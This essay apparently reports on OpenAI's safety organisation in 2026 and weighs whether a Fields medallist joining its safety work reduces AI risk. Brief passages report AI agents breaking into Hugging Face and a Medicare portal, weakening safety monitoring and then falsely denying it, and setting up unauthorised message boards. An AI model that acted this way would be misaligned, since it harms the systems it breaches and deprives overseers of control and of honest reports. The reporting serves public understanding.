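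At the end of July OpenAI also divided up the work of the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. It told TNW that it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the two accounts largely agree about who does the work. They disagree mostly about whether this still counts as a team. Splitting it by subject puts the risk experts closer to the engineers, but leaves only Jain responsible for all of these risks together, and Jain also has to run the rest of safety.

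Resignations and closed teams are weak evidence about influence, because reporters hear from people who leave in frustration but rarely from those who get their way and stay. Closing a team also did not always end its work, since Kokotajlo said that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, too, though he regretted not leaving sooner. The refused requests for computing power are much better evidence, because OpenAI had publicly promised to supply the team involved.

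### Safety methods in OpenAI's products

Safety researchers have had the most success fixing models. As Goldman notes, people who were mainly worried about future AI developed some of the best ways to stop current chatbots from writing malware or helping to make biological weapons.

The best-known example began in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper by Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train an AI to do something that is hard to define but easy to recognise. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised whatever the model scored highly. After about 900 comparisons it could do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on language models, with people comparing written answers. People preferred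 the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, joined OpenAI in 2024 and is probably the closest precedent for Tsimerman's move. He worked with Heidecke, Jain, Glaese and others on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train its reasoning models. They trained a model on written safety rules until it could recall the relevant ones and reason about them before answering. If someone asks for help with a fraud in an encoded message, a model that decodes the message and then considers the rule on fraud is more likely to refuse than one that has only learned to refuse certain phrasings, which may not recognise the request.

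OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to adopt both methods, because customers prefer a chatbot that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay, Barak saw some truth in the idea that safety will take care of itself, because people will pay for it as they use AI for more serious tasks, but he did not think anyone could rely on this. So safety research that improves the product has a good chance of being adopted even if the company cares mostly about sales. Getting the company to adopt something that costs it money or slows it down would be a better test of researchers' influence.

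### The slowdown of August 2026

TNW reported that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This is the best evidence that safety work can delay a model at OpenAI. The company had pledged in its safety policy to pause development at that level until it had better controls, and its Preparedness team existed to make such judgements.

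A written threshold has an advantage over a researcher's advice. A researcher who says in August that a model is too dangerous has to argue with colleagues who have spent months on it and want to finish. If the company agreed on the limit years earlier, the researcher only has to show that the model has reached it. The rule can also stay in force after the people who wrote it leave. Mądry had left his team two years before, and whatever remained of it had just been reorganized.

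But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and its staff were not the only people pushing for caution. Some of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, House Democrats had written to demand answers about rogue agents, and a British regulator was monitoring the problem. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the break-in might already have crossed the critical threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company would have found it hard to ignore its own rule only weeks later.

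The slowdown did not last long enough to stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which it said brought major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Three days later Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". This is consistent with the release, since "for much longer" implies that labs could still continue for some time. But if the company's most senior scientist has to argue for slowing down in public, an ordinary researcher is unlikely to persuade the company to do so in a meeting.

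### Incident reports and California's lawsuit

OpenAI has become more open about its agents' misbehaviour since the summer. In early September Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents publicly, and that he wanted one. OpenAI said it was working on one. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later it described two newer cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News quoted OpenAI as suggesting that this might be "benign" over-persistence, though the company admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

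Insiders such as Ball argued for disclosure, and researchers inside the company presumably had to find and explain the cases. Outside the company, the head of Hugging Face had also called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents, according to TNW. Under a California law in force since January, large developers already had to report the most serious incidents to a state office, though not to the public. Disclosure was still slow, which suggests that staff alone could not bring it about. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to the trade publication Information Age.

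California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came too late to explain the reports published in October, but it could change how much a researcher's warning counts. If an employee had written a memo in May warning that agents were setting up message boards without permission and might use them to coordinate an attack, the state could use it as evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. This gives executives a stronger reason to act on such memos, but also a reason to prefer that nobody writes them. Lawyers may also want to see researchers' warnings before anyone else does.

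### The employees' letter

On 28 July, two weeks before most of the summer's departures became public, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. Five days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324.

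Tsimerman's post welcoming the letter, which Rieger reported, came after he announced his move to OpenAI but apparently before he started there. It is therefore not evidence of how freely he can speak as an employee.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later, not a pause now. They were not rebelling against their managers either, since Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao also signed. Their signatures make the letter stronger evidence of what the industry believes, but a weaker test of whether staff can change a company's position.

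The letter had little visible short-term effect on the government. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. A lot of money is also at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. The New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. An OpenAI employee could thus sign a letter asking for government tools while the company's lobbyists opposed another form of government oversight.

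Employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" unless it withdrew certain guardrails on classified work. Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines, Engadget reported. The letter may have influenced Altman's decision, but he needed a position in any case, because a competitor had just taken a public stand and OpenAI was itself in talks with the Pentagon about classified work.

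### The pacing proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI each went further at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

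These steps slowed Anthropic down, so they are better evidence of influence than a new method in a product. The effect may be small, because smaller-scale research continues during the training delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's own researchers had been pushing in this direction. In September Jacob Coxon left the company, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. But Amodei already shared the researchers' fears and had signed the July letter himself, so it is hard to tell whether they persuaded him or he would have done the same without them.

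On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab held to a perplexity limit could still make its model more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

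Pachocki's part in this is the clearest case of a scientist's worry becoming company policy at OpenAI. He went from a public essay to a proposal under the chief executive's name in less than three months. However, he is the chief scientist, and the proposal does not bind OpenAI to anything until other labs agree. Fear of falling behind rivals makes it harder for any lab to slow down alone, but a public commitment by one lab also makes it awkward for another to offer nothing.

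### What employees can say in public

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing a great deal of money if they criticised it. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the terms in Vox after Kokotajlo refused to sign them. Departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company, and could not acknowledge that they had made this promise. If they refused to sign or broke the promise, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their pay. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. He promised to correct the paperwork, including for people who had already left.

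One former employee and one reporter did this within days. Kokotajlo had already resigned and was willing to give up his shares. A current employee would have found it much harder.

OpenAI's employees now voice general fears about AI quite freely. Ball wrote in September that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible", and the research scientist Alex Zhao has publicly compared the race between labs to the Manhattan Project. In July 2025, Barak called the way OpenAI's rival xAI had handled the safety of its Grok model "completely irresponsible". None of these remarks required anyone to reveal internal evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep private.

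Publishing such evidence is harder. Kokotajlo spoke in 2024 of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report, based on four sources, that at least two economists later left the company's economic research team partly over limits on what they could publish. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was turning into the company's propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then told staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. Kwon has a point, since a company that sells AI is responsible for its effects in a way that a university department is not. But the policy gives managers a reason to hold back a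 finding until they have a remedy to announce with it.

OpenAI may also hold research back to avoid helping attackers or competitors, which are the reasons Anthropic gives for its own redactions. But an outsider who sees only the finished paper cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a passage for one of these reasons or because the passage was embarrassing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also requires incident reports, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside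 the company. The act improves on ordinary whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that many risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The act does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who monitors OpenAI's agents for break-ins would probably qualify, but a mathematician who works on the theory of learning and happens to see something alarming in a colleague's results might not.

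## Whether joining a lab speeds up the danger

Tsimerman could make AI more dangerous by working at OpenAI, even if he persuades no one there. His research might help the company build more capable models sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare for them. His reputation might also make OpenAI look more responsible than it is, so that regulators, job applicants and the public trust it too much.

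A researcher can have one of these effects without the other. A famous mathematician who discovers nothing at OpenAI may still improve its reputation, while an unknown engineer with one good idea can speed up model development without improving the company's reputation.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer customer complaints, but the agent sometimes promises refunds the bank never approved. A safety researcher who gets the agent to do only what the bank intends has solved a small alignment problem. The bank can now use the agent, so it pays the lab, and the lab spends some of the money on a more capable model.

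Training from human feedback had this effect on a much larger scale. Christiano, Leike and their colleagues developed it as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, traces the role of safety researchers at those two labs and a third. At OpenAI, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as a safety project, because a model that can look things up should be more honest, and several safety researchers joined it. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

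DeepMind had paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 Irving helped start the company's first large language model, then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail, but he said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic built a general assistant partly so that its researchers would have something to align, according to its first paper.

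Safety research can also speed up AI before producing any results. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for larger models partly because researchers needed one capable enough to discuss human values with them.

Christiano has defended his work on human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo points to OpenAI's 2022 comparison, in which people preferred a small model trained with feedback to a much larger one that, on his reading of the results, had learned from examples alone. Beth Barnes of METR suggested caution because the small model had trained on the preferences of the people judging it, so it may have learned to please them in particular.

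This history is good evidence that safety researchers helped build the first popular chatbots. It is weaker evidence of how much sooner chatbots arrived because of them, since nobody can know what would have happened in 2022 without their work. A delay of two months would matter much less than one of two years. Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He mainly objects that people who feared powerful AI did so much to bring it about and found reasons not to notice.

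Working away from the company's commercial side did not prevent this. Jacob Hilton, whom Ngo names as a safety researcher on WebGPT, worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. He says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he was "relatively well-insulated" there. His project still led to the company's most successful product. Hilton doubts that researchers are as insulated now.

### Whether going faster early could be safer

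Some safety researchers have argued that early progress can reduce the danger. If the world keeps making computer chips but nobody knows how to get much out of them, a later discovery could put all those chips to use at once, and AI would improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. People who worry about this call the unused capacity an overhang and would prefer to use it up gradually. Christiano wrote that he would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending quickly.

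The overhang argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later. But successful products pay for more chip factories. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also remembers Altman using the overhang argument before news emerged that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip plants. And if AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves on existing chips, progress today brings that moment closer. Even a critic of Ngo's essay agreed in the comments that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. The critic leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which studies ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot fully check.

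### What safety tests measure

Safety and capability might be easier to separate in tests than in products. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* whether ordinary progress in AI would improve scores on common safety tests anyway. The title means presenting a more capable model as an advance in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Because the tests use different scales, they rescaled the scores on each one to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the twelve tests that spreads the models out most. Each model's weighted total became its capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

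Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. They used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It ranges from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the last two, the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

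| Safety test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers more questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people more equally in decisions | 33.2% |
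| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It is less likely to repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

ETHICS is about as closely correlated with general capability as the mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams are with each other (about 82%). A model can recognise the right thing to do because it knows a lot, without being any more inclined to do it. The more capable models did worse on the two tests at the bottom of the table, which measure behaviour.

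The choice of calibration measure can also matter. When a well-calibrated model says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. On language questions, one measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 96%, because it also improves when a model is right more often. So when a lab improves a model's Brier score, the model may know more but be no better at judging what it knows.

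The correlations Ren and colleagues found show that a researcher who tries to raise a model's score on a test such as ETHICS may succeed just by making the model more capable. They cannot show that any safety project sped up AI, because the study compared finished models. A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a test is good, since a meaningless test would have one too.

Their models are also at least two years old. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay openly based on intuitions rather than new measurements, is more hopeful. It describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow a written specification, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Some of that improvement may come from capability, since a more capable model is better at following a long set of rules. That would still be good news,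 but not evidence that safety researchers had caused it. One exception to the trend of more capable models being better aligned is the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which the most capable Claude model had the largest drop in safety when it worked in a team.

Tsimerman's possible projects carry different amounts of this risk. A proof that an agent cannot exceed its permissions does little to make the agent more capable, although customers may buy more agents if they trust them. A theory of how training data shapes a model is much riskier. If OpenAI can use it to find the examples that teach honesty, the company may also be able to find the ones that teach chemistry fastest. Research on teams of agents has the same problem, because agents that check one another's work are more useful as well as less harmful.

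Even research that measures the danger can increase it. After the Hugging Face attack, a METR researcher moved to OpenAI to measure how quickly AI systems might improve themselves, hoping to warn the world in time. Critics replied that a detailed model of self-improvement would show OpenAI which parts of the process to speed up.

### What a famous name could do for OpenAI

A Fields medallist may make OpenAI look responsible, but to show that this does harm, someone would have to find decisions that came out differently because of him.

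Documents would provide the best evidence of whether Tsimerman's joining OpenAI affected regulation. Suppose OpenAI's lobbyists told a Massachusetts legislator that compulsory audits were unnecessary because people like Tsimerman already worked on the company's safety, and the legislator gave that reason for voting against the audits. His working there would then have helped to weaken oversight. A fall in the number of new AI laws after July would prove very little, because so much else happened that summer.

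Comparing labs would help to estimate his effect on recruitment. If applications from mathematicians rose by 40% at OpenAI and 35% at Anthropic in the three months after his announcement, his move might explain the five-point difference. Most of the rise would probably have another cause, such as AI's success in mathematics. The newcomers' jobs would also matter, because a mathematician who follows him into safety research may reduce the risk, while one who helps to train the next model probably adds to it.

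Public trust is the easiest to test. A polling company could randomly split two thousand people into two equal groups and give both a short description of OpenAI, adding a sentence about Tsimerman for one group. It could then ask everyone whether the government should inspect the company's models. If the group that read about him was less likely to support inspections, that sentence would have caused the difference. The effect outside the poll would be smaller, since most people have probably never heard of him.

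The closest real case is Christiano's return to OpenAI in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) quotes the chair, Bret Taylor, praising his work as "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions". The Foundation also highlighted his government experience under two administrations. Christiano said that joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. The announcement shows that OpenAI sees some value in his reputation, but not that a regulator or customer changed their mind because of it. Christiano also has a formal role in overseeing the company, which Tsimerman does not have as far as public accounts show.

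Ngo thinks Christiano's first period at OpenAI had such an effect. Christiano had made good predictions about AI and thought carefully about alignment, and people in the field took this as a reason to trust OpenAI's strategy. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed part of that strategy internally, but could find no public criticism of the company from him in those years. Employees rarely criticise their employers publicly, which does little harm if everyone knows it, but misleads outsiders who take silence for approval.

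A well-known employee can also damage a lab's reputation by leaving, as happened to OpenAI in 2024. A researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague replied to Ngo that people listened to Kokotajlo's warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. Someone who had foreseen the problems and never joined would have struggled to get noticed. This reason for joining is weaker in Tsimerman's case, because reporters listened to him before he started there.

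### Whether someone else would do the work anyway

Tsimerman's defenders can reply that OpenAI will build its models with or without him. His choice should therefore be judged by the difference he makes, and an inequality can state what must be true for this reply to succeed.

Let s be the amount by which his work at OpenAI lowers the risk of catastrophe, and r the share of that reduction that a replacement would have achieved. Let a be the risk he adds, by speeding up the company or improving its reputation, and o the reduction he could achieve in the best job outside. He reduces the risk by joining if

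s(1 − r) > a,

and joining is his best choice only if

s(1 − r) − a > o.

In an invented example, s = 0.010, a = 0.002 and o = 0.003 percentage points, and r = 0.6. His own contribution to safety is 0.010 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.004 points. Subtracting the 0.002 points of risk he adds leaves a reduction of 0.002 points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that would save 160,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But the outside job would reduce the risk by 0.003 points, so he should take that job instead.

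The result depends heavily on r. With the other figures unchanged, joining helps if r is below 0.8 but is the best choice only if r is below 0.5. If OpenAI created the post for him and would otherwise have left it empty, r is zero and he lowers the risk by 0.008 points, far more than he could outside. If a dozen equally good researchers wanted the job, he might do almost no good by taking it.

The harm is harder to estimate. Suppose, again using an invented number, that each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point. The 0.002 points in the example would then mean bringing dangerous AI forward by about 18 hours. Most safety projects probably don't change the date at all, but a discovery as useful as training from human feedback might bring it forward by six months and add half a point to the risk. A one in a hundred chance of such a discovery would add 0.005 points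 on average, more than the 0.004 he contributes to safety in the example. The same discovery could also make AI much safer, so an estimate of s has to include unlikely successes too.

The comparison with a replacement has to cover harm as well as benefit. If someone else would have sped up OpenAI just as much, Tsimerman adds little risk by doing it. But he cannot assume that his safety research is irreplaceable while anyone could have made his contribution to capability. One reader of Ngo's essay called such reasoning "a kind of accounting fraud". The estimate for the outside job needs the same correction, since someone else might have filled that job too.

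80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, finds the argument from replacement weak in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, since updated). It reasons that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do less, whether the work is good or bad. High salaries and quick hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so an extra person means extra work. This makes Tsimerman's safety research more valuable, but it also makes any harm he does harder to excuse.

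Ngo adds that a replacement may be reasoning the same way. Before ChatGPT, the rivals most likely to launch a similar product also employed researchers who cared about safety and expected someone else to launch one. If ten people each assume that the other nine will do the work anyway, each counts their own harm as close to zero, though together they cause all of it. Ngo therefore suggests choosing as if for many people in a similar position. Tsimerman has a particular reason to do so, because other mathematicians may follow his example.

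### The advice on taking such jobs

80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated". It thinks some safety jobs at these companies are among the best available for reducing the risk, and guesses that much alignment research does more good than harm even when it speeds up the field. It recommends avoiding most other jobs there, including sales and work on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours (2024) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that events since the original version had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

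The guide also says that a safety job can turn into other work, and that some companies have suggested that applicants for safety roles try for other roles instead. A mathematician is especially at risk of this at a company that is trying to make its models better at mathematics. If OpenAI asked Tsimerman to set hard problems for a new model or judge its proofs, he would be improving its capability even if he was on a safety team.

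Irving left the industry for the UK's AI Security Institute, and explained that safety research inside the labs makes AI safer but also helps the whole field advance faster. He thought the arguments for doing this research were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team defended staying in a long reply to Ngo, while accepting that alignment research almost inevitably makes AI easier to sell, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. The team head argued that things could have gone worse, since current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and people can still read much of their reasoning. The reply added that even small improvements in models' behaviour matter if each generation is to help make the next one safe. Ngo thinks it was largely luck that things didn't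 go worse. He compares researchers who stay to people who fear a coming world war and work on more accurate weapons to spare civilians, only for the new weapons to attract more money to the arms race.

People who want to halt frontier AI usually advise against joining a lab. They think safety research there gives the company a reason to keep going while the hard problems of alignment remain unsolved. Many also think that government action is held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of research. On that view, someone who could help create that will should do so, which for a famous mathematician might mean a large value of o. The researcher Carl Shulman objects that a pause would achieve much more later, when AI is closer to being dangerous, and that a voluntary pause now could use up the chance to pause then. If he is right, someone still has to make the models safer in the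 meantime.

Several of these writers agree that anyone who joins should prepare to leave. 80,000 Hours advises keeping friends and money outside the company, and Ngo wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, so that others can see if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. The former METR researcher did something similar before starting at OpenAI, writing that the work could easily do more harm than good if the team could not publish something meaningful within four to six months. Tsimerman can return to his professorship, but in the printed interviews and reports from that summer he did not say what would make him leave OpenAI.

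The Anthropic team leader proposed another check, asking whether it would be good for every AI developer to know about a piece of research. If so, its purpose is probably not just to help one company win. By that standard, a theorem about safe agents that OpenAI lets Tsimerman publish is much easier to defend than one it keeps to itself. The team leader admitted publishing less than before, partly because some of the work would also make competitors' models more valuable.

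## How mathematicians judged the move and his motives

Mathematicians who commented on Tsimerman's move mostly asked why he would leave mathematics and rarely asked whether he could make AI safer at OpenAI. A motive can explain his behaviour without showing that his argument is wrong. To rebut it, a critic has to give a reason to doubt that AI safety is as important as he says, that he can help, that a lab is the best place for him to do so, or that OpenAI is an acceptable lab.

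### The medal, the money and the end of a competition

A mathematics blog post soon after the announcement suggested that the medal was a natural stopping point, that OpenAI pays better than a university, and that AI was making competitive problem solving less attractive.

Tsimerman had quit at his peak before. Quanta Magazine reports that he won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad at 15, got a perfect score the next year, and then retired from contests because he could only spoil his record. He was just as competitive about research. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he said. In the two years before the Fields Medal, he gave up side projects he enjoyed for work he thought would impress the judges.

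This explains the timing of his move quite well, but not his choice of subject, since he co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures in 2025, while he was still pursuing the medal.

Huxiu's Chinese news article *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026) puts annual pay at roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million for senior scientists at leading AI companies and $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. The gap may be narrower for a Fields medallist, since universities will pay a great deal to hire one. Money could explain a move to any AI company in any role, so it does little to explain why he chose safety.

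The point about competition is more specific to him. Mathematicians who compete with one another have strong norms about crediting ideas, which AI agents have no incentive to follow. Chess players can still hold tournaments because they keep computers out, but a mathematician often can't tell whether a rival's idea came from a model. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, also said in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas (quoted in Willison, 2026).

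One reader of the blog post replied that Tsimerman meant the problem solving in ordinary research, not in contests. This matters because someone who just likes solving problems may welcome a powerful tool, while someone who wants to be first faces new competition from it. Quanta's profile suggests that Tsimerman both likes solving problems and wants to be first. Another reader pointed out that young mathematicians need credit to find jobs, whether or not they are competitive.

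An anonymous commenter who knows Tsimerman a little warned against treating him as representative of the profession. The commenter described him as a very energetic man who has a black belt in judo, plays the piano, does improvised theatre, has co-written a play and cooks almost professionally, and suggested that he might simply need something new and might be bored with the technicalities of AI safety within two years.

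This is one person's impression, but the warning is sensible because a single unusual career is weak evidence about what other mathematicians will do. The prediction about boredom also matters to his argument. If he needs a year to learn the field, he would do only six months of useful work if he left after 18 months, compared with 24 months if he stayed for three years.

### Criticism and welcome

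The German science magazine Spektrum reported that Tsimerman's withdrawal from research had drawn harsh criticism. "What a dick move," one mathematics professor told Coda Story off the record. The insult gives no reason to think Tsimerman was wrong.

Other mathematicians gave Coda Story reasons for opposing the AI companies in general. Ila Varma, Tsimerman's colleague at Toronto, objected that the companies use mathematics, against the wishes of many mathematicians, to persuade society that AI is intelligent and should do people's thinking for them. Joshua Grochow of the University of Colorado Boulder similarly said the companies' sales pitch is that they have solved the intellectually hardest thing ever and can therefore solve everything. He accepted that the models now produce real new mathematics.

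Max Weinreich of the City University of New York wants mathematicians to use their intellectual authority to oppose AI's development. This answers Tsimerman's argument by proposing a different use for his reputation. He could have refused a job at OpenAI, said publicly why, and spent the following year campaigning for limits on the technology. Weinreich's main worries are environmental and financial, but someone who fears extinction could give the same advice. Whether it is better advice depends on how much governments would listen to one more famous opponent and how much Tsimerman can achieve in the lab. Luca Ambrogioni also answers the argument with his joke about Lionel Messi, in which he questions whether a number theorist has the right skills.

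OpenAI's researchers were delighted. 量子位 quotes Boaz Barak, who made a similar move in 2024, as saying he was humbled to welcome Tsimerman. Sébastien Bubeck, a former Microsoft vice-president now at OpenAI, expected the work to be a lot of fun. Barak is well placed to judge whether a theorist can be useful at OpenAI, but colleagues rarely voice doubts when they welcome a famous recruit.

The science writer Karmela Padavic-Callaghan, who interviewed Tsimerman for almost an hour at the congress, viewed his motives favourably. Ultracold's newsletter post about the interview, *World’s Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me*, describes his candour and "what seemed to be genuine altruism". Tsimerman said he had not yet found as much joy in AI research as in mathematics, but felt compelled to move because the risks were so great. When Padavic-Callaghan objected to "doomy" language about AI, he asked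 whether the same criticism would apply to someone who warned about nuclear weapons. He also wanted stringent tests of every new model, organised through international collaboration.

Tsimerman is probably not acting only for pleasure, since he is giving up work he enjoys for work he enjoys less. Padavic-Callaghan also notes that talk of danger benefits AI companies, but it can benefit them even when the speaker is sincere.

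### What he thinks AI takes from mathematics

Tsimerman's first post on X, in May, was a reply to Daniel Litt, another number theorist at Toronto, about how much of mathematical research consists of solving problems. According to 量子位, Tsimerman said almost all of it does. He gave the example of the Zilber–Pink conjecture, which broadly generalises the André–Oort conjecture he had helped to prove. It concerns geometric shapes that meet more often than expected from their dimensions. For instance, two lines placed at random in a room will almost never cross, so if many lines do cross, there is probably a reason. The conjecture describes what the reason must be in a much more abstract setting.

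Tsimerman wrote that his main field of research would disappear if someone proved the conjecture in general. Professors, postdocs and students who now work on special cases would have to find new problems, which he called disorienting, exhausting and not always fun. This used to happen rarely because a mathematician had to find the proof, but an AI system could now cause it in one field after another.

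Before the move, Huxiu reports, Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who helped check OpenAI's AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. He had once tried the same idea but dropped it because it was taking too long.

His decision about students follows from this view. He told Quanta he would not know how to guide a mathematics student with little interest in AI, which does not rule out students who want to work with it. According to Huxiu, he was compiling a list of resources for mathematicians who want to move into the field.

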